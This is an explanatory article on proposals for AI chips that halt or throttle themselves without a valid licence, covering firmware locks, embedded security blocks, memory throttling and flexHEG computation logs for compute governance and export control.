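# Narrow, Reversible Automated Enforcement Through AI Chips

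## Automatic enforcement on AI chips and the question it raises

Automatic enforcement on AI chips is a proposed way of limiting how much computing power people can use for artificial intelligence. A chip would stop, or slow to a small fraction of its speed, if it lacked a valid licence or if its work would break a rule. Most of the published designs date from 2024 or later and are meant to support either export controls or a future international agreement on AI development.

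Suppose a group of governments agrees that nobody may use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train an AI model without approval. A company has 10,000 chips in one data centre, and each chip holds a licence for 10^21 operations, an equal share of the limit. The company starts a larger training run without approval. If every chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, each one uses up its share in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The counter on each chip then reaches the licensed amount and the chip stops, without a visit from an inspector or an order from an official. If the company later obtains approval, it loads new licences and the chips start again.

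*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, describes a form of automatic enforcement in which firmware or hardware counts a chip's operations, and the chip shuts down or slows severely once it has used up its allotted operations. This is fast because nobody has to notice the violation, argue about it and send someone to stop it. But the same mechanism would also stop a company that had broken no rule if a counter failed, the licensing office made a mistake, or whoever held the keys wanted to harm the company. One suggested remedy is to automate only narrow steps that people can undo afterwards. The open question is whether that would preserve the speed while reducing the danger of automatic enforcement.

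### Chips, computation and signatures

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The proposals mostly concern the expensive chips that operators link together by the thousands in data centres, and do not cover phones or home computers.

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a large body of data. Training takes more computation than any other part of developing a model. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and the same chips can do both jobs. A simple counter on a chip therefore records that the chip has done work, but not whether that work was training or inference.

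The count is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on the figures developers report, and that no jurisdiction it surveys has an independent technical means of checking them.

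Computation attracts regulators because it is easier to monitor and control than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons. Large training runs need big, power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect. Sellers can withhold physical chips from a buyer, but withholding data or algorithms is much harder. The amount of computation can be measured. Finally, a few companies control key steps in making advanced chips, so a feature they agreed to build in would reach nearly every new chip.

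Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. The manufacturer can usually update it, so it could add a firmware lock to chips that customers have already bought, whereas a lock in the circuits would require a new generation of hardware.

A digital signature lets a device check where a message came from. The signer computes the signature from the message and a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot use that key to create a new one, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. A chip licence would be a short signed message that permits one particular chip to do a set amount of work. The person, agency or group that holds the private key is the authoriser. The signature proves that the authoriser issued the licence, but not whether the authoriser was right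 to issue it or to refuse the next one.

Attestation uses the same mathematics in the other direction. A device signs a report on its own state, such as which firmware it is running, and someone far away checks the signature. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, already has the parts for this, including keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon and a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware.

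### Detection, decision and action

Enforcing a rule involves detecting a breach, deciding on a response and carrying it out. A machine can do any one of these jobs while people do the others. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) makes this separation explicit for AI chips. Its circuits only slow the chip down. The trigger could come from a detector on the chip or a signed message from an outside authority, provided that neither the AI model nor the chip's user can tamper with the trigger's path. The separation makes engineering easier, but it also means that a fast and reliable throttle can depend on a poor detector.

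The mildest arrangement is a monitor that only reports to people, such as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, which tracks the health, location and integrity of chips in data centres. NVIDIA first offered it as an optional tool, but on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it against smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. According to NVIDIA, the program on the customer's machines is read-only, so it collects measurements without changing the host computer's configuration. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, a person has to decide what that means and what to do about it.

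The most extreme form of automatic enforcement is a system with authority to attack. For example, software might infer from satellite images and network traffic that a foreign data centre is conducting a forbidden training run, decide to stop it, and then break into the building's cooling controls or launch a missile, all without human approval. The attack would affect other people's property and could kill people.

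A chip that halts itself lies between the two.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor that reports to people | Automatic | People | People |
| Chip that halts itself | Automatic | Automatic, under a rule that people set beforehand | Automatic, on that chip only |
| System empowered to use cyberattack or force | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, on outside targets |

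The self-halting chip is as automated as the attacking system, because no person intervenes at the moment of enforcement in either. It falls in the middle because the only thing it can do directly is stop its own work. It also needs much less judgement, since comparing a counter with a number is far simpler than inferring from scattered signs what is happening inside someone else's building. A halt can still cause harm, particularly if thousands of chips stop together.

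People can also decide when chips should stop, while the halt itself remains automatic. If an audit showed that a developer had broken a regulation, an authority could decline to renew the developer's licences, and each chip would stop when its current licence expired. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes pairing AI chips with a second processor that enforces rules on them, calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a "stop" message, but blocking messages does not help if the chip needs a new "go" message to continue. The drawback is that chips would also stop if the authority lost its network connection and could not renew their licences.

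Advocates describe the resulting power in different ways. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024), by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, defines offline licensing as a scheme in which a chip needs an active licence and uses it up over time or as it works. The paper says that this does not imply a capability to shut chips down remotely at will, and it does not advocate one. This differs less from the off-switch description than it seems to, because much depends on the validity period, the time a chip can run on one licence. An authority that refuses to renew a licence may have to wait up to a year for the refusal to take effect if licences last a year, but only up to an hour if they last an hour, which is very close to having a switch.

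### What "narrow", "reversible" and "automatic" mean

A response is automatic if the chip acts on a detected condition without a person first approving that particular case. People write the rule and may review the result afterward.

A response is narrow if it has few triggers, affects few devices and can take few kinds of action. A response can meet some of these criteria but not others. For example, a licence check has a single trigger and a single action, but if every chip of a popular model needs a licence from the same office, one failure in that office could affect all of them.

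Enforcement actions can also be more or less narrow. The offline-licensing scheme that RAND, an American research organisation, described in 2024 would drop an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its computing performance, which for most purposes is the same as turning it off. Ma and Forzani aim for a milder effect. They restricted parts of the memory system on a simulated NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, and measured the loss of speed. Slowing one shared memory cache's response to an eighth of its normal speed cut performance by 80 per cent in the stage where a language model generates its answer, but barely affected the earlier stage where it processes the prompt. A chip could therefore in principle slow one kind of work while barely affecting another. The tests covered only inference in a simulator, so they don't show how well the same controls would pick out a forbidden training run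 on a real chip.

A response is reversible if someone can restore the chip to full use afterwards, even if they cannot undo the effects of the stop, such as a missed deadline or an interrupted service.

A design can have some of these properties without the others. Some proposals would have a chip blow its own microscopic fuses when it detects someone breaking into its enclosure. This is automatic and very narrow, because it has one trigger and affects one device, but it is permanent. Requiring a chip to have a licence to do any work is reversible, because a new licence restores everything, but it is not narrow in what it blocks. When a cloud company suspends one customer's account after an employee has reviewed the evidence, the step is narrow and reversible but not automatic.

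### Where the proposals came from

The idea grew out of export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but officials had no reliable way to tell who held a chip once it left the country. As part of the 2023 rules, the Commerce Department asked for ways to limit the training of large AI models through hardware, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions. The idea had at least one forerunner, a 2021 paper on "digitizing" export controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

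Three publications in early 2024 shaped the debate. On 8 January, Aarne, Fist and Withers introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. They proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. They argued that much of the technology already existed in commercial products, but that makers had generally not built it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. They estimated that leading firms could add this protection in 18 months to four years.

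Ten days later RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues that gave the field its other common name. The paper examines two mechanisms: offline licensing, and a "fixed set" that would allow fast communication only among a group of chips approved in advance. It also discusses ways an attacker might defeat such measures.

Sastry and colleagues followed in February with a much broader survey. They sorted the uses of computing power in governance into visibility (finding out who is building what), allocation (steering computing power towards some projects and away from others) and enforcement. They list "hardware-based remote enforcement" as one of four entries under enforcement. They also warn of leaked secrets and concentrated power.

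The trigger for a halt changed as the idea spread. Export controls restrict who can have a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) kept export controls in its title but presented licensing as a way to prevent unregulated training of dangerous models, and by 2025 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposed limiting the amount of computation. Such a limit is harder to enforce on a chip than a licence for that chip, because a training run is spread over thousands of chips and each one counts only its own share.

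### The position in December 2026

No AI chip with a governance lock of this kind is known to be in general use. Ansari, who rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, put embedded off-switches and remote disablement in the class that still "requires R&D", which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. In July Ma and Forzani also described earlier enforcement ideas as largely policy proposals. NVIDIA has said that neither it nor any remote actor can disable its GPUs. "There is no kill switch," it said in a statement that Wccftech carried from Reuters. NVIDIA has an interest in reassuring its customers, but its statement agrees with the engineering literature. New hardware would also be slow to arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace those already installed.

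Some chip firms already sell processors with features that a customer must pay to unlock, and RAND compared its scheme to one of these products, Intel On Demand. A commercial lock protects revenue, usually from customers who have little reason to attack it with laboratory equipment, while a governance lock would have to hold against companies or states that badly wanted the computation.

US legislation is moving towards monitoring. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that in early December 2026 the Chip Security Act cleared the last obstacle to being included in the annual defence bill. The act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips either track the chips' location or keep a monitored inventory of them. With either measure, people would know where a chip is and decide for themselves how to respond.

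No lock is in service, so nobody can count how often one has stopped the right chips or the wrong ones, and the evidence has to be indirect. Engineering designs show what a chip could do if its parts worked as intended. Analysis can separate reversible responses from irreversible ones, and calculations and models can estimate how quickly a halt would have to come, though their assumptions may be wrong. Remote lockouts and automatic pauses in other industries have histories of failure and recovery, but the machines and the stakes are different. Experts have judged how feasible the proposals are and how open to abuse, and public records show what governments, chipmakers and buyers will accept.

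## Engineering designs for chips that stop without a licence

### Why the switch works by expiry

An expiring licence can work as a remote off-switch because a chip's owner can block a "stop" message but cannot forge the next licence. James Petrie, who has published two designs of this kind, calls the mechanism a "deadman's switch" in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, after the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. He argues that AI chips need one because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

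Refusing to issue more licences may not stop a chip quickly, even if each licence has a short validity period, because the owner can first use up every licence already issued. An authoriser that issues a year's supply of weekly licences in January cannot stop the chip in February. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that before issuing more licences, authorisers could ask for signed proof that the chip has used its earlier ones.

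### Licence, meter and throttle

The offline-licensing scheme that Kulp and colleagues published at RAND has three parts. A meter counts something the chip does, a licence sets how much of it the chip may do, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the count reaches the limit. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues revisited the scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), after a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

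The licence limits whatever the meter counts. Kulp and colleagues listed several candidates, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and the amount of data moved to memory. A limit on data passing between chips would mainly affect large jobs spread over many chips, and would hardly affect a researcher using only one. A limit on energy or running time would apply to everything the chip did. O'Gara and colleagues point out that several meters would be harder to tamper with than one, and would let regulators adapt if AI developers came to depend on different resources.

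Some of the counters already exist. Ansari cites RAND's observation that NVIDIA's H100 tracks its floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use, and that engineers could add logic to keep each count below a licensed maximum. This would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari also considers it the weakest against a determined owner, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

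### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie set out to describe the simplest lock that a manufacturer could add to chips already in use. The manufacturer would send out new firmware containing the lock, and the chip's start-up process would have to reject altered firmware and older versions without the lock.

A licence in this design is a small file. It contains a device ID, which identifies one chip; a licence ID, which is the licence's serial number; and an allowance of clock cycles, which are ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The authoriser signs the whole file. The chip then works through four steps.

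1. When it starts, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence. It checks that the device ID matches its own, that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a reasonable number (not negative, for instance). It also checks the signature against the authoriser's public key, which is part of the firmware.
2. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computation until it gets it.
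3. If a licence passes, the chip records the licence ID as used, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The device ID prevents an owner from buying one licence and running 10,000 chips on it. The licence ID prevents a chip from using the same licence twice.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 × 10^9 cycles a second, it lasts

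10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

If the operator starts the chip at noon on a Monday, the meter reaches zero shortly before 7:30 a.m. the following Monday. The operator can avoid an interruption by storing the next licence in advance, since the chip will find it when it returns to the first step. A chip running continuously would use about 54 licences a year, so a data centre with 10,000 chips would need about 540,000.

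The licence has no expiry date. If the chip's clock slowed to 1.2 gigahertz to save power, the same licence would last 9.6 days. A licence stored on a chip in a warehouse would still work whenever somebody switched the chip on. An authoriser who declined to renew would therefore know how much more work the chip could do, but not when it would stop. A dated licence would solve this problem but would need a clock on the chip that the owner could not set back.

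Petrie accepts that the meter cannot tell one kind of work from another, because the design is only meant to turn chips on or off. Petrie therefore thinks the design should be easier to build than the cryptocurrency mining limits that NVIDIA put into some of its graphics cards in 2021, which had to recognise a particular kind of work.

The hardest part may be recording which licences the chip has already used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner can rewrite it. Petrie suggests using eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow once and never restore, but estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip running on 6.8-day licences for five years would need about 268 fuses. If it had only 100 to spare, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, which would limit how quickly the authoriser could stop the chip.

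Switching the chip off makes the shortage worse, because the chip loses whatever remains of its current licence. An operator who restarts a chip after two days loses almost five days of paid-for or approved use and needs another licence. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes instead that the chip generate a random number each time it starts and the authoriser sign a reply to that number. The chip would not need a record of old licences, but it could not start until the authoriser had answered.

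The H100's public documentation describes protection against reinstalling old firmware. Petrie infers that the chip must have some secure permanent memory, since this protection depends on it, but could not establish how much of that memory is free.

Chip owners would have little to do beyond sending the authoriser a list of device IDs, by email if necessary, and receiving a batch of licences in return, so even a data centre with no internet connection could take part. Petrie thinks a regulator should decide who gets licences and manufacturers should only distribute them, because a company might be reluctant to refuse its own customers.

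### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design depends on one program and a few supporting pieces of hardware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie instead proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block has its own meter and checks its own licences.

When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip passes it to the authoriser, probably through the owner's computers. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits and, if the signature is valid, adds the licensed amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the piece of "essential logic" it controls.

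Essential logic is any small part of the chip that is needed for correct results, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that reads the first digit of an address and sends data left if the digit is 0 and right if it is 1. The switch needs very few transistors, but a calculation cannot give the right answer if data keep going to the wrong place.

The nonce does the job that the licence ID does in the firmware design. An old licence answers an old nonce, so it is of no use again, and the block does not have to keep a permanent record of what it has used. This works only if nonces practically never repeat. Petrie proposes nonces of 128 binary digits, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and compares this number with the licences that authorisers might issue over five years:

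1,000 blocks per chip × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences per block per day × 5 years × 365 days = 3.65 × 10^12.

The paper gives the answer as 36 × 10^12, about ten times too high for those factors. That figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a number Petrie uses elsewhere in the paper. The error makes no practical difference, because the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10^26 with the smaller total and about 1 in 10^25 with the larger.

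The locks would take up little of the chip. Most of a security block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, for which Petrie relies on a published design of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors,

or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

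Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough. The signature checker alone fills nine-tenths of Petrie's budget, and makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a small cryptographic circuit against physical attack takes extra space. The objection is reasonable, but it does not rule out the design, because even if the protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would occupy only 1.5 per cent of the chip. Chip layout may be the greater difficulty. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of additional blocks could complicate it, because signals have to arrive within tight time limits.

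Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to repair a broken network connection before their chips stop. A power cut would erase this reserve, because every allowance must start from zero when the power returns. A data centre with 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would then need 100 million new licences, one for each block, before it could resume full operation. A chip with the firmware lock could restart by itself if the operator had stored a spare licence on it.

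Renewal would also be difficult for data centres that deliberately have no internet connection, because each chip would have to send out nonces. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, and notes that owners may worry about what else could leave with them. That estimate fits a chip with somewhat under 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks and 128-bit nonces, each chip would send 160 kilobytes at each renewal.

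### Halting or slowing down

Both of Petrie's designs stop the chip completely. Ansari reports that the RAND scheme instead leaves an unlicensed chip with 1 per cent of its computing performance.

One per cent is very little for a single large project. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, have used up their licences and the owner wants to run another 10^25 operations. The table shows how long that would take under different responses. One of these is the 80 per cent slowdown that Ma and Forzani obtained in simulated inference, on the assumption that a training run would slow by the same proportion.

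| Response when the licence runs out | Speed that remains | Time for another 10^25 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 per cent | 29 days |
| Memory throttle (Ma and Forzani) | About 20 per cent | 145 days |
| RAND scheme | 1 per cent | 7.9 years |
| Full halt (Petrie) | 0 | Never |

The 1 per cent of speed left to an unlicensed chip matters more when an owner has many chips. One million chips running at 1 per cent would do as much work as 10,000 at full speed, at least on jobs that divide easily among them. A government worried about a country with a very large stock of chips might therefore insist on a full halt, while one worried about a single smuggled rack could accept 1 per cent.

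Slowing a chip rather than stopping it has advantages for an owner who has done nothing wrong. A chip that still works at 1 per cent could save the current state of a job or help an engineer find out why the licence had failed, provided the throttle did not also cut off memory. Petrie's four steps for the firmware lock do not include saving work before a halt. Anyone adding a brief grace period would have to decide how much computation to allow, as RAND did when it chose 1 per cent.

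Ma and Forzani object to a complete shutdown because it disrupts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. To see whether a throttle could be more selective, they simulated six ordinary workloads, including scientific computing and graphics, alongside the language-model calculations. Restricting the memory system slowed the other workloads far less than the language model, except for a scientific program that relies heavily on one of the restricted memories. Disabling some of the chip's processing cores slowed nearly everything. A memory throttle could therefore be narrower than a lock that stops all work, but Ma and Forzani did not connect theirs to a licence.

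Their throttles also act quickly. The chip would switch between levels in one clock cycle, and performance in the simulation settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the simulated chip's speed of 1.41 gigahertz, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds (the paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error). By either figure, the chip halts or slows almost immediately once the meter reads zero, and nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the licence, which lasts days, to run out.

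### Firmware now or silicon later

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept of the firmware lock in three months and a more robust version in six. Chips could have the lock within a year, compared with two to four years for a lock in new hardware. These were rough guesses about what a willing manufacturer could do, made without access to any chip's internal details. That year has long passed, and no such lock is known to be in general use.

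The firmware lock can be added to chips already sold. This becomes more valuable over time because, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, manufacturers keep producing more chips without governance features. But owners have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require this by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and that manufacturers could make their warranties depend on it. Each updated chip could then send a signed report showing that it was running the new firmware and could not return to the old.

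The firmware lock trades stronger protection for speed. It relies on the chip's existing security features, which designers built mainly to keep cloud customers' data apart. If a manufacturer signs and releases flawed firmware, chips that never move to a later version keep the flaw. Security blocks put the logic in the silicon, so an update can't replace it with a flawed version or repair flaws it already has.

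CNAS recommended that exported chips first receive a firmware licence as an additional precaution in countries with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would be tamper-evident, so that interference left marks an inspector could find, and eventually tamper-proof, which would make inspections less necessary.

Petrie hoped that firmware and hardware locks could use identical licences, so that authorisers would not have to start again when better chips arrived. The embedded design has made this harder because its security blocks need thousands of replies to numbers that the chip must first generate, whereas a firmware licence is one file per chip that the authoriser can prepare weeks ahead. The rules about who deserves a licence could stay the same, but the system that issues licences would need rebuilding.

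### Which adversaries the locks could resist

CNAS classified the settings in which a lock might have to work by how much owners would spend on attacks and whether they minded being discovered. O'Gara and colleagues adopted the same scheme. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, owners spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" setting, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In an "openly adversarial" setting, they spend very large sums and do not mind who knows.

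The firmware lock suits the first setting best. Petrie says the lock is vulnerable to physical attack without further hardware changes, and mainly aims to prevent cheap ways of bypassing it that would work on thousands of chips at once. Unannounced inspections would help deter owners who fear discovery, but they would also rely on people, and the system's appeal is that it enforces the rule without them.

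Petrie's embedded design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is meant to resist a stronger adversary. The main one is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend at most $100,000 on each chip, so the lock would succeed if defeating it reliably cost more than that. Petrie treats resisting a national government that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal. A government might have helped design or make the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

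Redundancy makes Petrie's design harder to attack. An attacker usually needs to get past a computer system's defences only once, but here the attacker must defeat many security blocks, because a chip with most of its blocks still locked gives useless results. If a method worked on any one block 99.9 per cent of the time, and the attacker had to defeat all 10,000 without a failure, the chance of unlocking a whole chip would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker would then have to repeat the process on the next chip.

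The calculation assumes that success on one block is independent of success on the next. That would be false if all the blocks shared a design flaw, and 10,000 copies would then be little better than one. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use a different signature method, chosen to withstand future quantum computers. Some would replace random nonces with a counter stored in permanent memory. Others would use no cryptography but would store a long list of secret digits, also held by the authoriser, and each licence would have to supply the digits the block requested.

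Ansari groups adversaries by their resources and reaches a similar conclusion about scale. Ordinary companies would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing methods can largely address. Well-funded groups could attack some chips physically. Governments with specialised laboratories could take almost any chip apart, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a government to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A weakness that someone introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious, because every chip produced would have it. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to compare with it.

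Ansari concludes that a lock does not have to be perfect. For companies and private groups, evading it has to cost more than complying. For governments, an attack only has to leave evidence, as opening a container does when nuclear inspectors have sealed it. This standard is sensible for a treaty between countries that admit inspectors, but it offers less against a country that has left the treaty and does not care about the evidence.

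Physical attacks on the chip remain possible under all these designs, and RAND itself called for more research into whether such mechanisms can stay secure when an adversary has the chip. Ma and Forzani consider both an AI model with wide access to the computer and a person with physical access to the chip, but they assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits.

### What a working prototype can measure

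Redundant security blocks help against attackers, but if one faulty block can spoil a chip's results, each extra block makes accidental failure more likely. Suppose a block wrongly locks itself once in a million years of operation. A chip with 10,000 blocks would then have about a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful halt each year, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 100 halts a year. Petrie recognises that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects the usual methods of testing chip components to keep the risk low. That may be right, but nobody has a real figure for the failure rate, so the one used here is invented.

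Meters could cause false stops too. If a chip has two meters and they disagree, Petrie would have it discard the rest of its licence, since the disagreement could be a sign of tampering, but a worn-out part could also cause it. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same problem with alarms on protective enclosures, where a false-alarm rate that is hardly noticeable on one chip can become a serious nuisance in a cluster of thousands.

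A working device from a neighbouring field suggests what engineers could learn by building a prototype. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate that sits between a processor and an accelerator, the part of the chip that does the heavy arithmetic. The gate is built on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate passes on a job's instructions only after checking the whole job and confirming that its sequence number is higher than the last one accepted. This resembles the licence check in Petrie's firmware design, except that each approval covers one small job instead of a week of work.

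In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. One pass of the model involves 210 jobs, so the gate would add about two milliseconds per pass if the delays add up. Petrie's papers give no comparable figures for how often a lock would wrongly stop a chip or how much delay it would add.

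These results don't rule out rare failures. After 21,000 correct releases in a row, the rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as one in 7,000 jobs, or about one every 33 passes of the model, at the 95 per cent confidence level. El-Hadedy also proved that the part of the gate that releases jobs follows its rules for every possible input, but the proof covers the circuit as written and doesn't account for components wearing out. El-Hadedy excluded physical attacks and assumed that untrusted software could not reset the gate or change its key.

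The study also excluded denial of service, meaning deliberate attempts to stop legitimate work. The software that carries jobs to the gate can still withhold them. This omission is reasonable for a device that protects one accelerator from faulty software, but for a licence lock it would leave out the case where an authoriser, or someone who has broken into the authoriser's office, stops the chips of an owner who has obeyed the rules.

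To learn how a licence lock on AI chips behaves, engineers would have to run a large cluster with it for months and count the unintended halts. They would also have to cut the power to see whether the chips regain their licences within minutes or still lack them the next day.

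## Engineering designs for chips that enforce rules

A licence lock limits how much work a chip does, but it cannot add up the work that thousands of chips put into one model. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a more ambitious design in which a second processor checks each AI chip's work against a set of rules. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as Davidad, came up with the concept, and a three-part report commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency developed it in detail in April 2025.

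### The flexHEG device

A flexHEG device consists of an AI chip with its memory, a guarantee processor, and a tamper-resistant enclosure that holds them. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside the device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this position an interlock. All data and instructions reach the AI chip through the guarantee processor, so it can read and block them. It also encrypts data leaving the device, so only devices that receive the right key can use it.

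The network card, which connects a server to the rest of a data centre, may be the easiest place to put an interlock, because operators can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. Encrypting data there also takes little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends towards the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent as much computing power as the chip itself has, compared with 11 per cent for everything it exchanges with its memory.

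If sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the AI chip. The circuit that does this is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The rules are software. Petrie and Aarne's sample code for checking an update counts the valid signatures from different approved signers and accepts the update once the count reaches a set number. Changing one figure within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than changing the whole system, and an update can alter the list of signers. Each ruleset has a limited lifetime, perhaps three months. If the owner has not installed a newer one by then, the chip stops or falls back to a restricted mode. As with licences, expiry prevents an owner from simply ignoring the authority.

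Countries that distrust each other would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device could lock if the two disagreed. This protects against a hidden back door in either processor, but a fault in either one would also stop the chip. Three processors that decide by majority would tolerate one fault.

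### Counting the computation behind a result

The training limit in this design applies to a result, such as a finished model, rather than to a chip. The devices track it in four steps.

1. The operator switches the chips off and on again, which clears their memory. Each guarantee processor starts a new log with its own count at zero.
2. The guarantee processor adds every FLOP that its chip performs to that count.
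3. When the chip sends data to another device, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, with a separate entry for each device whose work could have contributed to the data.
4. The receiving device copies any new entries into its own log. If it already has an entry for a device, it keeps the larger number.

The sum of the log's entries is the total computation used to produce the result. The encrypted connection lets the receiving device check that the log came from another guarantee processor and that nobody altered it on the way. Before each operation, the guarantee processor can check whether the new total would exceed the limit, and block the operation if it would.

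Suppose an owner has two devices, A and B, and the limit is 4,000 FLOP, which is unrealistically low but makes the example easy to follow.

| Event | Log on device A | Log on device B | FLOP behind the newest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
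| A performs 800 more | A 2,800, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,800 |
| The owner asks A for an operation of 500 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Would be 4,300, so A blocks it |

The separate entries prevent double counting. If each device kept only a running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 FLOP to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, even though B's total already included A's 2,000. A would then stop a run that still had 1,000 FLOP left.

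The owner could also have A and B work separately, performing 2,500 FLOP each. Both devices would allow this, because each result is under the limit. They would block the owner from combining the two results, because the combined result would have taken 5,000 FLOP to produce. By then the chips would already have performed all 5,000 FLOP, so the rule prevents the owner from getting the forbidden model but not from doing the forbidden amount of computing.

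The log records everything that could have influenced a result, including unrelated work that a chip has done since it last restarted. This makes it hard to cheat the count, but an operator who forgot to restart the chips between jobs could reach the limit too early. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log for one million devices would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large cluster routinely exchange.

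Data from outside the system is harder to handle. An owner could train a model up to the limit, save it, restart the chips, and load the saved model as though it were ordinary training data. The new log would start at zero. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. An auditor could inspect outside data and sign a statement that people had produced it, or the guarantee processor could reject large amounts of data unless someone had registered it months earlier.

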